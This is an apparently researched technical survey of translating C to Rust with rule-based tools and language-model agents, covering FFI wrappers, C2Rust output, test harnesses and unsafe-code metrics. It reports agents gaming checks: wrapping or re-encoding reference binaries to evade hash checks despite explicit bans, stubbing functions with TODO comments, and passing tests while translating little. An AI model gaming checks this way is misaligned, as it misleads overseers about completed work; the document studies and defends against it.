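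A separate experiment tested whether a prohibition in the prompt would be enough to prevent violations when agents had internet access. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged violations on 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models. Between 79% and 95% of the flagged runs involved looking up the program's source code, so wrapping was a small part of the problem. These rates don't transfer directly to C-to-Rust work, where the agent has the source from the start, is allowed to read it, and would only need to compile it to wrap the original program.

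Newer runs on the same benchmark show more elaborate versions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) identifies 96 runs that broke the rules and sorts their methods into types. Some submissions passed control to the reference program at run time or linked a precompiled reference library. Others hid a program in another language behind a thin layer of Rust or C. Another method was to extract the reference binary, for example from memory, and encode it so that the hash check would no longer detect it.

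All of this happened under explicit rules against copying or wrapping the reference. On the two tasks in Salle and colleagues' main analysis, 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule did so before the agent first replaced its history with a summary, while the prohibition was still in the model's context. Wrapping in particular began before any summary. Salle and colleagues found that these summaries often omit such rules, but that can't explain violations that came before the first one. A written ban on FFI in a translation prompt is therefore worth having, but compliance also needs to be checked.

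### When foreign code may stay

A Rust program can contain foreign code for good reasons. The video decoder rav1d is a Rust port of dav1d, a C decoder for the AV1 format. Crane (2024) explains in *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder* that the developers moved the C code to Rust but kept dav1d's hand-written assembly for speed. Reusing the assembly was one of the project's stated goals.

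dav1d has about 50,000 lines of C and 250,000 of assembly, so a simple count of foreign lines would make rav1d look mostly untranslated. Crane's defence concerns where the risk lies. A decoder reads complicated files from untrusted sources, and most exploitable bugs have historically been in the code that parses the format. That code is now in Rust. The assembly mainly works on buffers of simple values, using data that the Rust code has already validated.

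Crane gives no figures for the history of such bugs, and Rust's guarantees don't cover the assembly, where one bad write could still corrupt the program's memory. The developers acknowledge this and plan to keep fuzzing and analysing those routines. Because they state what remains in assembly and why, others can challenge the decision. A translator that silently leaves the parser, the dangerous part, in C gives the user neither piece of information.

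rav1d also shows how much work can remain after the tests pass. The developers began with C2Rust's unsafe translation, so they had a complete Rust program from the start and could run dav1d's tests on every commit. They had estimated about seven person-months for the project. Rewriting the unsafe Rust by hand brought the total to more than 20.

### Building and running without the C

The most direct way to check for a wrapper is to build and test the Rust project without the original C code. A tester records the expected outputs, copies only the Rust project to a clean machine, builds it there and runs the tests. The outputs have to be recorded in advance because a test that runs both versions side by side, as ACTOR's validation does, needs the original.

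If the build succeeds and the tests pass, the Rust does not need the C source files. The buffer wrapper fails immediately, because its build script can't find `buf.c`. Other variants can survive, depending on what else the tester removes:

| What the Rust project relies on | With only the C source removed | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| C source for some or all functions | Build fails | Nothing further needed |
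| A precompiled library inside the project | Passes | Deleting compiled files before the build |
| The original program, run as a subprocess | Passes if the program is still installed | Removing the program from the machine |
| A package that bundles the same C library | Passes if the package is available | Reviewing dependencies and building offline |
| C source or a compiled program stored as data in a Rust file | Passes | Inspecting large blocks of data and logging which programs the build and tests start |

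These outcomes follow from how each variant works. The last row is plausible for a translation tool, since the encoded binaries in Salle and colleagues' runs are close to it. Matching hashes would catch an exact copy of the original program, but not a re-encoded one or a library compiled again with different options.

The clean machine will usually still contain some C. Rust's standard library calls the system's C library on most platforms, and the program also needs any declared exception, such as rav1d's assembly, in order to work. The tester therefore needs a list of permitted foreign code, agreed before the translation starts.

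Passing the test shows that the program's logic is now in the Rust project, apart from whatever is on that list, but not that the Rust is memory-safe. The raw-pointer version of `buf_get` contains no C and would pass, even though it still lacks a bounds check.

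## Line-by-line translation into unsafe Rust

C2Rust, Galois and Immunant's rule-based translator, turns whole C programs into Rust like the raw-pointer `buf_get`. According to Immunant's documentation, *C2Rust*, the tool's primary goal is to preserve functionality so that test suites keep passing, and getting to safe and idiomatic Rust ultimately takes manual work.

### How C2Rust works

C2Rust needs the exact compiler commands that build the C program, because these determine which headers and options apply. It passes each source file to Clang, a C compiler that other tools can use as a library. Clang first runs the preprocessor, which pastes in header files, replaces macros with their definitions and removes code that the current settings disable. It then parses and type-checks the result. Galois' *C2rust* explains that parsing alone isn't enough because C converts between types silently,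 and the types determine what an operator does and whether it can overflow.

Clang outputs a syntax tree, in which each node represents one piece of the program, such as a loop or an addition, and carries its type. C2Rust converts this tree into a Rust syntax tree and prints it. Most nodes have a direct counterpart in Rust. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026) lists the main ones: C functions become `extern "C"` functions, global variables become `static mut`, pointer arithmetic becomes a call to `offset`, and calls to the C standard library stay as foreign calls. Rust has no `goto`, so when a C function uses it, C2Rust works out the possible paths through the function and rebuilds them from loops and branches.

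Larsen (2018), in *C2Rust*, shows the tool's output for a small buffer library much like the one in this text. Following that pattern, and leaving out the type definition, the declaration of `realloc` and some casts, two of the buffer functions would look like this:

```rust
#[no_mangle]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn buf_push(mut b: *mut Buf, mut v: libc::c_int) {
    if (*b).len == (*b).cap {
        (*b).cap = if (*b).cap != 0 { (2 as size_t).wrapping_mul((*b).cap) } else { 4 };
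        (*b).data = realloc(
            (*b).data as *mut libc::c_void,
            (*b).cap.wrapping_mul(size_of::<libc::c_int>()),
        ) as *mut libc::c_int;
    }
    let fresh0 = (*b).len;
    (*b).len = (*b).len.wrapping_add(1);
    *(*b).data.offset(fresh0 as isize) = v;
}

#[no_mangle]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn buf_get(mut b: *const Buf, mut i: size_t) -> libc::c_int {
    return *(*b).data.offset(i as isize);
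}
```

The `wrapping` methods reproduce C's unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around to zero when a number gets too large. `fresh0` holds the old length because `b->len++` in C returns the value before the increment.

### An out-of-range index in the translated buffer

Suppose a caller again pushes 10, 20 and 30 and then asks for index 4. On the first push, `len` and `cap` are both zero, so `cap` becomes 4 and `realloc` reserves 16 bytes, enough for four four-byte integers. In `buf_get`, `offset(4)` moves the pointer 16 bytes forward, to just after the array, and the `*` reads the four bytes there, which are either used for something else or unused. The C version does the same.

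C2Rust has no basis for adding a check because, as Sartakov notes, it has no information about bounds. A programmer can see that `len` counts the elements in `data`, but the C types don't record this. The use-after-free also remains, since the borrow checker doesn't track raw pointers. Reading index 3, the unfilled slot, is if anything a worse problem in Rust than in C, because Rust always treats reading an uninitialised integer as undefined behaviour and C is less strict.

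The translation does gain one thing. A Rust caller has to write `unsafe` to call `buf_get`, so the danger is at least labelled.

Like rule-based translators, language models can carry bugs from C into Rust. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to translate 2,653 C programs and found that some classes of C vulnerability persist in the Rust.

### Why a test score favours this form

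A translator that turns the buffer into a `Vec` has to decide that three fields form one growable array, which code frees it, and what happens when an index is out of range, and it can get any of these wrong. A line-by-line translation postpones these decisions by giving each C statement its own Rust counterpart, which leaves fewer places where the two programs can diverge.

Of the 30 causes that Schesch and Ernst identified for ACTOR's failures, nine concern input processing. In three of these, the C program stops at the first zero byte in the input, but the Rust version processes all of it. A transliteration calls the same C library functions as the original, so it would normally stop at the same byte. On one set of 42 synthetic programs, many with complicated macros, C2Rust passed 38 and ACTOR passed 31 to 36, depending on the agent software.

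Literal translation can also fail. The signature program SPHINCS+ declares the function `randombytes` with different return types in two files. C2Rust reproduced both declarations, and the resulting program compiled but failed in all 128 configurations.

Once a transliteration passes its tests, making it safer can lower its score. *Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewrite that replaced a raw pointer with a `Vec` of 14 elements. The old code wrote through the pointer at index 14 without a bounds check. The new code panicked there, because index 14 is one past the end of the vector, and a test failed. The model then fixed the code by using `push`, which lengthens the vector. The final version is better than the pointer code, but the intermediate version scored worse, so a process that keeps only the best-scoring attempt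 would have gone back to the pointer.

The risk of breaking a program grows with the number of functions rewritten. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of breaking a test, and failed rewrites are not undone, a program with 168 functions has only about an 18% chance (0.99^168) of still passing every test.

### What the preprocessor discards

C2Rust translates code after preprocessing, so it translates only one version of the program. C projects often use `#ifdef` to include code for a particular platform or an optional feature. SPHINCS+ compiles into 128 different programs from one source this way. Branches that are inactive during translation are left out of the Rust. Preprocessing also expands macros, so if a programmer wrote a calculation once as a macro with a helpful name, the Rust repeats the expanded code at each use.

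*Hayroll* (Peng, Kasikci and colleagues, 2026) recovers much of this without changing C2Rust. The tool works out which settings activate each line of C, runs C2Rust under enough configurations to cover every line, and merges the results using `#[cfg]`, Rust's mechanism for conditional compilation. It also inserts harmless markers in the C so that it can find the expanded macros in the Rust and turn them back into functions or macros. In tests on about 63,000 lines of C, it preserved 53% of macro uses.

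Hayroll's output passes the same tests as plain C2Rust output, so recovering configurations does not raise the test score unless the tests build more than one of them. TRACTOR's SPHINCS+ tests do, and an early version of ACTOR failed them because it had hard-coded a single hash function, which broke the other 127 configurations.

### The case for transliterating first

Transliteration is still a reasonable first step. In *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, Hong and Ryu propose running a series of passes over C2Rust's output, each of which analyses and replaces one unsafe feature or unidiomatic pattern. Compilers similarly use a separate pass for each optimisation.

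Their example is a function that divides a numerator by a denominator. It writes the answer through a pointer called `res` and returns −1 if the denominator is zero. One pass determines which pointers own their memory, then converts pointers to `Box`, Rust's owning pointer, or to references. Another detects that `res` only carries the result out, and makes the function return `Option<i32>` instead. This prevents a caller from forgetting to check for −1 and printing the answer after a failed division.

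By November 2025, researchers had published analyses for pointers to single objects, for locks, and for unions with a tag that records which field is in use. Hong and Ryu still listed pointers to arrays, such as the buffer's `data`, as an open problem.

Passes can also interfere with each other. In Larsen's 2018 slides, converting a quicksort from raw pointers to references stops the call that swaps two elements from compiling, because it borrows the array mutably twice. The clean fix is the built-in `arr.swap(i, j)`, which Larsen says takes human insight. In *Translating C to Rust* (2025), Larsen concluded that analysis and rewriting alone scale poorly and that combining them with language models looked promising.

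Sartakov tried such a combination on iodine, a program of about 12,500 lines that carries internet traffic inside DNS queries. C2Rust translates the whole program, and a language-model agent then rewrites one function at a time, starting with those that call no others. Each rewrite must pass two checks. The first requires the project to compile and meet explicit criteria, such as having no `unsafe` in function signatures and using slices (pointers that carry a length) instead of raw pointers to buffers. The second runs the tunnel on real traffic for at least 30 seconds. If that fails, the agent gets a comparison of what the old and new code did.

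Running the program after every step proved necessary. When Sartakov put locks around three global variables at once, the code compiled and the tunnel connected, but the program deadlocked and no data moved. Adding the locks one at a time exposed two separate faults.

The translation took 37 hours of a developer's time. A person chose the order of work and handled problems that crossed function boundaries. C2Rust caused one of these problems by translating each file separately, which turned each structure shared between files into several Rust types that the compiler treats as unrelated. Functions using these types could not be moved until someone merged the copies.

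### Starting again from the C

Schesch and Ernst reached the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, translating from scratch was more effective than repairing an unsafe Rust program, even where C2Rust's output behaved correctly. On a small texture generator, C2Rust produced about 1,600 lines, 31% of them unsafe. Laertes, which uses rules to replace raw pointers, left the unsafe share at 31%, and C2SaferRust lowered it to 27%. ACTOR, which worked from the C code, produced 556 lines with essentially no unsafe code.

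The repair tools also inherited C2Rust's failure on SPHINCS+, and C2SaferRust introduced further failures by changing function signatures that the test harness depended on. A third tool, Crown, changed nothing in the benchmark's smaller programs, because their C-compatible signatures required raw pointers.

This is good evidence against those particular tools, but it doesn't isolate the effect of starting from C2Rust output instead of C. ACTOR is an agent that sees the whole project and can reorganise it, while C2SaferRust rewrites pieces of fewer than 150 lines. A fairer test would give the C to one agent and the C2Rust output to another copy of the same agent. Sartakov's study doesn't make this comparison either, since it covers a single program and has no version translated from scratch.

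The TRACTOR programme is funding both routes. Galois and Immunant describe a step-by-step refactoring loop in Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*. Intel instead aims for a memory-safe translation first, arguing that safe code is easier to refactor.

### How much unsafe code the later passes remove

Published results vary widely, and they count different things:

| System | Programs | What it counts | Change from C2Rust's output |
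|---|---|---|---|
| Laertes, run by Schesch and Ernst | TRACTOR benchmark | Unsafe share | 70% to 66% |
| C2SaferRust, run by Schesch and Ernst | TRACTOR benchmark | Unsafe share | 70% to 59% |
| Gao and colleagues | 28 C projects | Raw pointers in local variables | 19% fewer |
| *ENCRUST* | `cat` | Lines in unsafe blocks | 5,625 to 3,407 (39% fewer) |
| *ENCRUST* | `pwd` | Lines in unsafe blocks | 4,201 to 1,180 (72% fewer) |
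| Sartakov | iodine | Pointer arithmetic and low-level memory operations | 463 to 198 (57% fewer) |

`pwd` is the smallest of the seven Unix utilities in the *ENCRUST* evaluation, so its 72% may overstate how well the method works. In `cat`, the number of function calls inside unsafe blocks rose slightly, from 1,038 to 1,076, while the number of unsafe lines fell.

In iodine, Sartakov removed 95% of the C-style function declarations and export markers, but only 57% of the unsafe patterns inside function bodies, where the memory errors happen. He attributes the rest to the boundary with C, where raw pointers are hard to avoid. However, about 75 of the 99 remaining uses of pointer arithmetic are in the server's main file, and they include indexing into the program's own table of users. Another pass could presumably turn that table into a `Vec`.

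People have turned C2Rust output into fully safe Rust. Immunant lists eight significant ports and labels five of them fully safe, including rav1d. Two of the eight are ports of the same C library, libyaml. One is fully unsafe with minor cleanup, and a widely known Rust package for reading YAML files uses it. The other is a safe fork of the first, by a different developer. A transliteration that works can be put into use as it is, even if nobody goes on to make it safe.

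### When the first stage becomes the final result

*ENCRUST* keeps the program compiling and passing all its tests while rewriting it function by function. If the model fails five times to rewrite a function, the pipeline silently restores the unsafe version and moves on. This is sensible because it stops one difficult function from holding up the rest. But the test score stays at 100% however many functions the model fails to rewrite, as it does in a pipeline that falls back to C.

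If that score is the whole reward, the transliteration already earns the maximum, and later passes can only take more time or lower the score. In that case, stopping there is specification gaming. The same code isn't gaming when its developer calls it an unsafe first draft, as with the fully unsafe libyaml port.

Coding agents have already submitted transliterations as finished work, including the five cmark translations that passed every test but failed the audit. No published training run shows a model becoming more likely to transliterate when it is rewarded for passing tests, so the claim that this would happen is still an inference from how the reward is built.

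Sartakov's first gate removes the incentive to translate individual functions line by line, because a function that still takes raw pointers to its buffers doesn't count as ported, even if it passes the tests. Scoring each stage separately also helps. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85% success for its first, C-like translation and 52% for the idiomatic version that follows. A reward based only on the first stage would not reflect the lower success rate of the second.

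## Test harnesses that require C-compatible interfaces

When C tests link against a Rust library, the library needs some unsafe code at the boundary. Whether a high share of unsafe code is the translator's fault depends on how much the boundary requires, which is less clear.

### What C tests need from the buffer library

A C test for the buffer might contain these lines:

```c
Buf *b = buf_new();
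buf_push(b, 10);
assert(buf_get(b, 0) == 10);
```

The C compiler turns each call into a reference to a symbol such as `buf_get`, and the linker looks for that symbol in the Rust library. Rust normally alters function names when it compiles them, so the library has to export the plain name. It also has to accept arguments in the form C sends them. The buffer arrives as a bare address, with nothing to say who owns the memory or whether it is still valid, so the parameter is a raw pointer. The `Vec` version can meet these requirements with three extra functions:

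```rust
use std::ffi::c_int;

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub extern "C" fn buf_new() -> *mut Buf { Box::into_raw(Box::new(Buf::new())) }

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn buf_push(b: *mut Buf, v: c_int) {
    let b = unsafe { &mut *b };
    b.push(v);
}

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn buf_get(b: *const Buf, i: usize) -> c_int {
    let b = unsafe { &*b };
    b.get(i).unwrap_or(0)
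}
```

`no_mangle` keeps the function's name, and `extern "C"` selects C's calling convention. Passing index 4 now returns 0 instead of reading past the array. The C signature cannot represent `None`, so the wrapper must return some number or stop the program. The wrapper also cannot check whether `b` is a valid pointer, so a caller who passes an invalid one still causes undefined behaviour.

The two unsafe functions make up about 40% of the lines in this translation because the library is tiny. With 1,000 lines of safe code behind the same three functions, the unsafe share would be below 1%.

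Data layouts can push unsafe code further in. Suppose the test also checks that `b->len` is 1. The compiled C reads `len` at a fixed distance from the start of the structure, so the Rust structure needs the same fields in the same order:

```rust
#[repr(C)]
pub struct Buf { data: *mut c_int, len: usize, cap: usize }
```

A `Vec` can't replace these fields, because Rust does not promise any particular layout for it. The translator could pass the test in any of three other ways. It could copy the numbers into a `Vec` at the start of every call and back at the end, which makes each push slower as the buffer grows. It could build a slice from `data` and `len` in one unsafe step and use ordinary bounds-checked indexing after that. Or it could work on the raw fields everywhere, as C2Rust does.

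### ACTOR on the TRACTOR benchmark

Schesch and Ernst tested their agent ACTOR under this kind of harness. The agent never sees the benchmark's tests. When it translates a library, they prompt it to export symbols and keep the exact C signatures. In a second step, the agent checks that the translation reproduces the C code's behaviour, including its bugs. It writes its own tests, working up from low-level functions to their callers, and repairs any mismatch it finds.

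They ran ACTOR with three commercial coding agents, Kiro, Claude Code and Codex, and scored every system on 338 cases. Of these, 128 are builds of a single program, SPHINCS+, so the table separates them:

| System | All 338 cases | SPHINCS+ (128 builds) | The other 210 | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | 325 | 128 | 197 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 319 | 116 | 203 | 53% |
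| ACTOR with Codex | 244 | 44 | 200 | 39% |
| C2Rust | 204 | 0 | 204 | 70% |
| C2SaferRust | 154 | 0 | 154 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, a single query | 154 | 0 | 154 | 10% |
| SmartC2Rust | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2% |

ACTOR's lead over C2Rust comes entirely from SPHINCS+. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust passes slightly more than any version of ACTOR, so the safer translations have no advantage on those tests.

SmartC2Rust needs a program it can run, so for a library somebody has to write a C driver for each function. Only 48 of its translations compiled, and its figure of 2% unsafe code covers about 7,000 lines, compared with 47,000 for ACTOR with Kiro. The figure therefore does not show that the benchmark can be translated with so little unsafe code.

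Checking the Rust against the original C helped ACTOR a great deal on SPHINCS+, where Kiro passed only 36 builds without that step. On one set of 42 synthetic cases, however, the number of passes stayed at 31 with the step added, while the code grew from about 8,000 lines to 12,000 and the unsafe share rose from 24% to 31%. These changes came from the agent repairing its work against tests it had written itself.

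### Safer signatures that fail the tests

C2SaferRust may change a function parameter from `*mut c_char`, a raw pointer to characters, to `&[u8]`, a slice of bytes. A slice consists of an address and a length, but the C caller passes only an address. Schesch and Ernst report that the resulting library is safer but fails to link against the harness.

C2Rust's translations passed all 123 small cases in the benchmark's first battery. After C2SaferRust rewrote them, all 123 still compiled but only 93 passed. The share of unsafe code fell from 57% to 20% on the synthetic cases and from 33% to 6% on the rest. Schesch and Ernst describe this as trading correctness for safety, which is accurate if the library must be a drop-in replacement for the C. But a function can't run if it doesn't link, so these failures don't show whether it computes the right answer.

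An experiment with ACTOR's prompts produced an even larger drop. When the agent translated 149 libraries using the prompt meant for stand-alone programs, four passed. The agent had written idiomatic Rust that compiled but exported no symbols that C could call. Using the library prompt for stand-alone programs did almost no harm, and 59 of 61 passed.

If this harness were used as a training reward, those 145 failed libraries would score the same as an empty file. A model would presumably learn to export C functions, which is right when C code will call the library. The reward would not favor keeping unsafe code close to the exports, because the thin wrapper and the raw-pointer version of `buf_get` pass the same tests. Both predictions are inferences from the scoring rule.

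### How much of ACTOR's unsafe code the harness explains

Schesch and Ernst counted 14,791 unsafe constructs in about 56,000 lines of ACTOR's Rust:

| Construct | Count | Fraction of total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-pointer types in signatures and casts | 5,957 | 40% |
| Pointer arithmetic | 3,931 | 27% |
| C-string and pointer conversions | 2,194 | 15% |
| Preserving the C ABI | 1,648 | 11% |
| Reading, writing or copying through pointers | 527 | 4% |
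| Everything else | 534 | 4% |

They attribute most of this to the harness. They say it directly caused nearly 2,000 declarations at the boundary between C and Rust, and indirectly caused most of the remaining constructs, in the code that uses those declarations. The counts alone can't confirm the indirect effect.

It is plausible for pointer types and string conversions, which any C interface needs. The prompt may also have widened the interface, because it asks for C signatures on "all public C functions". In C, a function is visible to other files unless the programmer marks it `static`. An agent that takes "public" to mean visible to other files would put raw pointers in the signatures of helper functions that no test calls.

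Pointer arithmetic is harder to explain by the need for a C-compatible interface, because once a wrapper has turned an address and a length into a slice, the code behind it can use checked indexes. ACTOR's output contains more than two uses of pointer arithmetic for every construct that preserves the ABI.

The three coding agents also wrote different amounts of unsafe code for the same harness. On 44 larger cases, Codex passed 41 with an unsafe share of 48%, Kiro passed 42 with 67%, and Claude Code passed 43 with 78%. Because the interface was the same, at least 30 percentage points of Claude Code's share came from its own choices.

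On SPHINCS+, the less safe translation scores better on the tests. Kiro's version has an unsafe share of 64% and passes all 128 builds. Claude Code's has an unsafe share of 25% but fails 12 builds because of the incomplete copying mentioned earlier. Kiro's version avoids this bug by passing a raw pointer, which makes every byte available. The bug is real and probably easy to fix, but a process that keeps the higher-scoring translation would choose Kiro's despite its larger unsafe share.

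ACTOR can write idiomatic Rust. When the TRACTOR team ran six new translators on libgit2, the library behind many Git tools, only ACTOR came close to a correct translation. Its code also received the highest score for idiomatic style, 4.2 out of 5.

### CRUST-Bench: tests that call safe Rust

The CRUST-Bench harness tests translations through Rust interfaces rather than C ones. For each of its 100 C projects, Khatry and colleagues wrote the Rust types and function signatures by hand and adapted the C tests to call them. Each function body contains only `unimplemented!()`, a placeholder that stops the program, and the translator has to replace it. The interfaces cover 3,085 functions, and 56% of these take references as arguments. The annotators implemented 20 of the projects themselves to check that the interfaces were workable.

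Such an interface would require the buffer to have the method `get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<i32>`, which the tests would call directly. The raw-pointer `buf_get` would not compile with those tests. Unsafe code inside the method could still compile, because only the prompt bans it.

Scores have risen quickly. In the original 2025 evaluation the best model passed 37 projects when it could see failing tests and repair its code. Later results include:

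| System | Saw the tests while translating | Projects passed | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from the benchmark's leaderboard | No | 43 of 100 | Not available |
| GPT-5, from the benchmark's leaderboard | Yes | 70 of 100 | Not available |
| ACTOR with Kiro | No | 56 of 87 | 1% |
| ACTOR with Kiro | Yes | 82 of 87 | 1% |

Schesch and Ernst left out 13 projects whose tests contained errors, which the benchmark's developers have since fixed. Most of the gap between ACTOR's two scores comes from tests whose expected results the C code never produces. Small trained models score far lower. Feng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter DepTrans model passed 5 of the 100 projects.

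ACTOR's unsafe share is 1% on CRUST-Bench and 50% on TRACTOR. This gap is the best evidence that the harness causes unsafe code, but the benchmarks differ in more than their interfaces. They contain different programs, and CRUST-Bench gives the translator a finished safe design. A person has therefore already made decisions such as turning three C fields into one `Vec`, which are a large part of the work.

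*ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can write the interfaces too. Its system translated 24 of the benchmark's projects, most of them over 1,000 lines long. It passed 22 with the hand-written interfaces, with an average unsafe share of 0.06%, and also passed 22 with interfaces it had generated itself, with an average of 0.11%. A safe design therefore doesn't have to come from a person, at least for projects of this size.

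Generating interfaces creates another risk because the pipeline must also translate the tests to match. In a comparison without ORBIT's planning and checking steps, the same coding agent translated LTRE, a regular expression library. The project compiled and its tests passed, but it implemented only 64% of the C functions and 3% of the original test cases. Some open-source models also replaced the `unimplemented!()` placeholder with a TODO comment, so the function looked finished. Farrukh and colleagues now check for both. In these cases, C-to-Rust agents met the stated checks without completing the translation, even though no C interface was involved.

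C2Rust's scores on CRUST-Bench depend heavily on how the evaluator connects the tests to the code. Wang and colleagues recorded 98%. Farrukh and colleagues found that it passed 5 of 24 projects, with crashes causing most of the failures, and Schesch and Ernst recorded 0 of 87. C2Rust's functions don't fit the benchmark's safe interfaces, so each team presumably handled the mismatch differently.

### Keeping the C interface separate from the safe code

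A translator can satisfy a test harness that requires a C interface while keeping raw pointers out of the main code. Intel's IDEAS does this by splitting its output into two crates, one with the safe translation and one with a C-compatible wrapper for each function.

A standard tool called bindgen generates the wrapper's signature from the C header, and the model writes only the body. IDEAS rejects the answer if any byte of the signature has changed, which rules out the error that C2SaferRust made. IDEAS then replaces the old function in the original C program with the new one and runs the tests on the combined program. When everything has been translated, the user can discard the wrappers and keep only safe Rust.

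The wrappers rely on converters that copy a C structure into its Rust counterpart and back. In Intel's example, the converter turns a linked list of raw pointers into a list of `Box` values by copying every block. Crossing the boundary therefore takes longer as the structure grows, which matters because TRACTOR also measures performance. The model writes both the converters and their tests, and Intel warns that it could hack the reward by writing converters that do nothing or tests that always pass. Intel presents this as a remaining risk and reports no cases of it.

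On the second TRACTOR battery, IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73 of 80 projects (91%) without using any tests during translation, and 75 when it could use them. ACTOR with Claude Code passed 79 of 86 cases (92%), with unsafe shares of 41% and 78% on the battery's two halves. The comparison is rough because the sets of cases differ slightly and the models may differ too, but it suggests that a translator can do about equally well on this harness with all of its unsafe code in the wrappers.

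Safe code can also be incomplete. Intel used IDEAS to translate about 112,000 lines of libgit2 and its command-line example, with only the compiler as a check. The result compiled and had no unsafe blocks, but `git blame` crashed immediately, and several file-system functions were stubs. A developer working with a coding agent then took eight hours and about $6.50 in model costs to get `git blame` to produce exactly the right output.

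*ENCRUST* uses wrappers temporarily. The pipeline splits each function in C2Rust's output into a safe inner function and a wrapper that keeps the old name and raw-pointer signature, so callers that have not been translated yet still work. Later it tries to delete each wrapper and have the callers use the inner function directly, but undoes the change if the project stops compiling or a test fails. According to *ENCRUST*, the deletion succeeded for 1,210 of 1,514 wrappers.

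Deleting a wrapper sometimes moves its unsafe code into the callers. In the Unix utility `cat`, the function `gettext_quote` had one wrapper that converted a raw pointer into a C string. After the wrapper was deleted, two callers each did this conversion in their own unsafe block, and `gettext_quote` still returned a raw pointer.

The pipeline reduced the number of unsafe lines by 38% across 15 programs and libraries. Seven of these are Unix utilities whose tests are scripts that run the finished program, so no outside harness requires C signatures on their internal functions. Most of the unsafe code remaining in these utilities is left over from C2Rust.

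### When a high unsafe share reflects the specification

DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching what a skilled Rust developer would write. Even that developer would write unsafe functions at the boundary of a drop-in replacement for a C library, so that goal conflicts with the harness less than ACTOR's 50% suggests. It is useful to distinguish unsafe code that converts values at a required C function from unsafe code anywhere else.

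For a very small library, the specification alone can cause a high unsafe share. The cases in TRACTOR's first battery average between 31 and 65 lines of C, about the size of the buffer, which is still around 40% unsafe after a careful translation. In a larger library with few exported functions, the same share would mean the translator had carried raw pointers into code that didn't need them.

Shared data is the main exception. If C callers read a structure's fields, or keep a pointer into its memory between calls, the Rust code has to leave that data where the callers access it. Copying it into safe types may be too slow or break the caller's pointer. Unsafe code can then be justified deep inside the library, but only in functions that touch the shared data. If the header hides the structure's fields from callers, as it could for `Buf`, this justification mostly disappears.

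An evaluator can separate the two sources by fixing the list of exported functions and shared structures before translation starts, then reporting one unsafe share for the wrappers and another for the remaining code. IDEAS makes this easy because its wrappers are in a separate crate. A more direct test would give one translator the same libraries twice, once with the C interface and once with a safe Rust interface, and compare the code behind them. ACTOR's prompt swap came close by producing idiomatic versions of 149 libraries, but the C harness could run almost none of them.

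## Copying the C program's bugs or fixing them

An equivalence test treats the C program's output as correct, even when a bug produced it. A translator that copies every bug will therefore pass more tests than one that fixes a few, although removing memory bugs is the main reason to translate. Whether a difference between the two programs should count against the Rust translation depends on what the C program was doing at that point.

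### Three kinds of odd behaviour

Some oddities are undefined behaviour, such as memory errors or signed integer overflow, so there is no correct output to copy.

Other behaviour is defined but surprising. When C's `sscanf` looks for a number in the text "12abc", it reads 12 and ignores the letters. Every C compiler has to do the same, and somebody may rely on it.

In other cases the C does something definite that nobody ever specified. One program in the TRACTOR benchmark prints its entire input when the search pattern is empty, and its source doesn't show whether the programmer wanted this. (The C standard uses "unspecified behaviour" in a narrower sense, for matters such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments.)

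Compiler settings can move an operation from one group to another. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026), from the verification company Runtime Verification, describes translating a video parser from the Linux kernel into safe Rust. The parser multiplies three numbers in signed 32-bit arithmetic, and the product can overflow. Linux developers compile the kernel with an option that makes the result wrap around, so the overflow is defined there. The C test build lacked that option, and its results differed from the Rust version's until Klaus rebuilt it with the kernel's settings.

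### The safe input set

Li and colleagues, who built ACToR, exclude memory errors from their definition of a correct translation. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, they define a set U of safe inputs and require equivalence only on that set:

```
U = all inputs that trigger no memory error in C
R(x) = C(x) for every x in U
```

Outside U, the Rust translation may do anything that safe Rust allows, such as stopping with an error or returning a default value. The compiler ensures that it doesn't corrupt memory.

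Suppose a caller fills the buffer with 10, 20, 30 and 40, then reads index 4, one past the end. With the GNU C library on 64-bit Linux, the allocator rounds the buffer's 16-byte array up to 24 usable bytes, so the C usually reads unused padding and returns 0. A safe Rust lookup written as `self.data[i]` panics. A naive comparison marks the Rust wrong because it crashed where the C printed 0. The raw-pointer translation reads the same padding and passes. The C-compatible wrapper from the previous section also passes, but by coincidence, because it returns 0 for any bad index.

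The input is outside U, so the panic is correct under Li and colleagues' definition, but their software only approximates that definition. ACToR's testing agent looks for inputs on which the two programs disagree, and it can add a test only if the C runs successfully on it. A checker also compiles the C in two ways, for example at different optimisation levels, and requires identical output from both. This removes many unstable results. Judging by the design of these checks, though, index 4 could pass both, since the C exits normally and would probably print 0 in both builds. The translating agent would then have to make safe Rust return 0 for a bad index. Because ACToR forbids unsafe code, the result would be an invented value and not a vulnerability.

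U excludes only inputs that cause memory errors. An input that overflows a signed integer without causing a memory error stays in U, even where the C standard doesn't define the result.

In formal verification, a related idea called refinement requires every behaviour of the translation to be one that the original program permits. C permits any result when behaviour is undefined, so the translation may panic in those cases. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) presents R2C2, a tool that tries to prove a translation correct or find an input on which it fails. Its published examples distinguish incorrect translations from a case where the input causes undefined behaviour.

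### ACTOR's instruction to copy bugs

Schesch and Ernst take a stricter approach with their agent ACTOR. In their translation prompt, they write "Do NOT fix bugs in the original C code" and ask the agent to reproduce incorrect behaviour exactly. The prompt contains no explicit exception for memory errors.

ACTOR's translations still differ from the C in ways that look like fixes. Of the 30 causes of failure that Schesch and Ernst identified, 14 involve odd behaviour in the C:

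| What the C does | What the Rust does | Causes |
|---|---|---|
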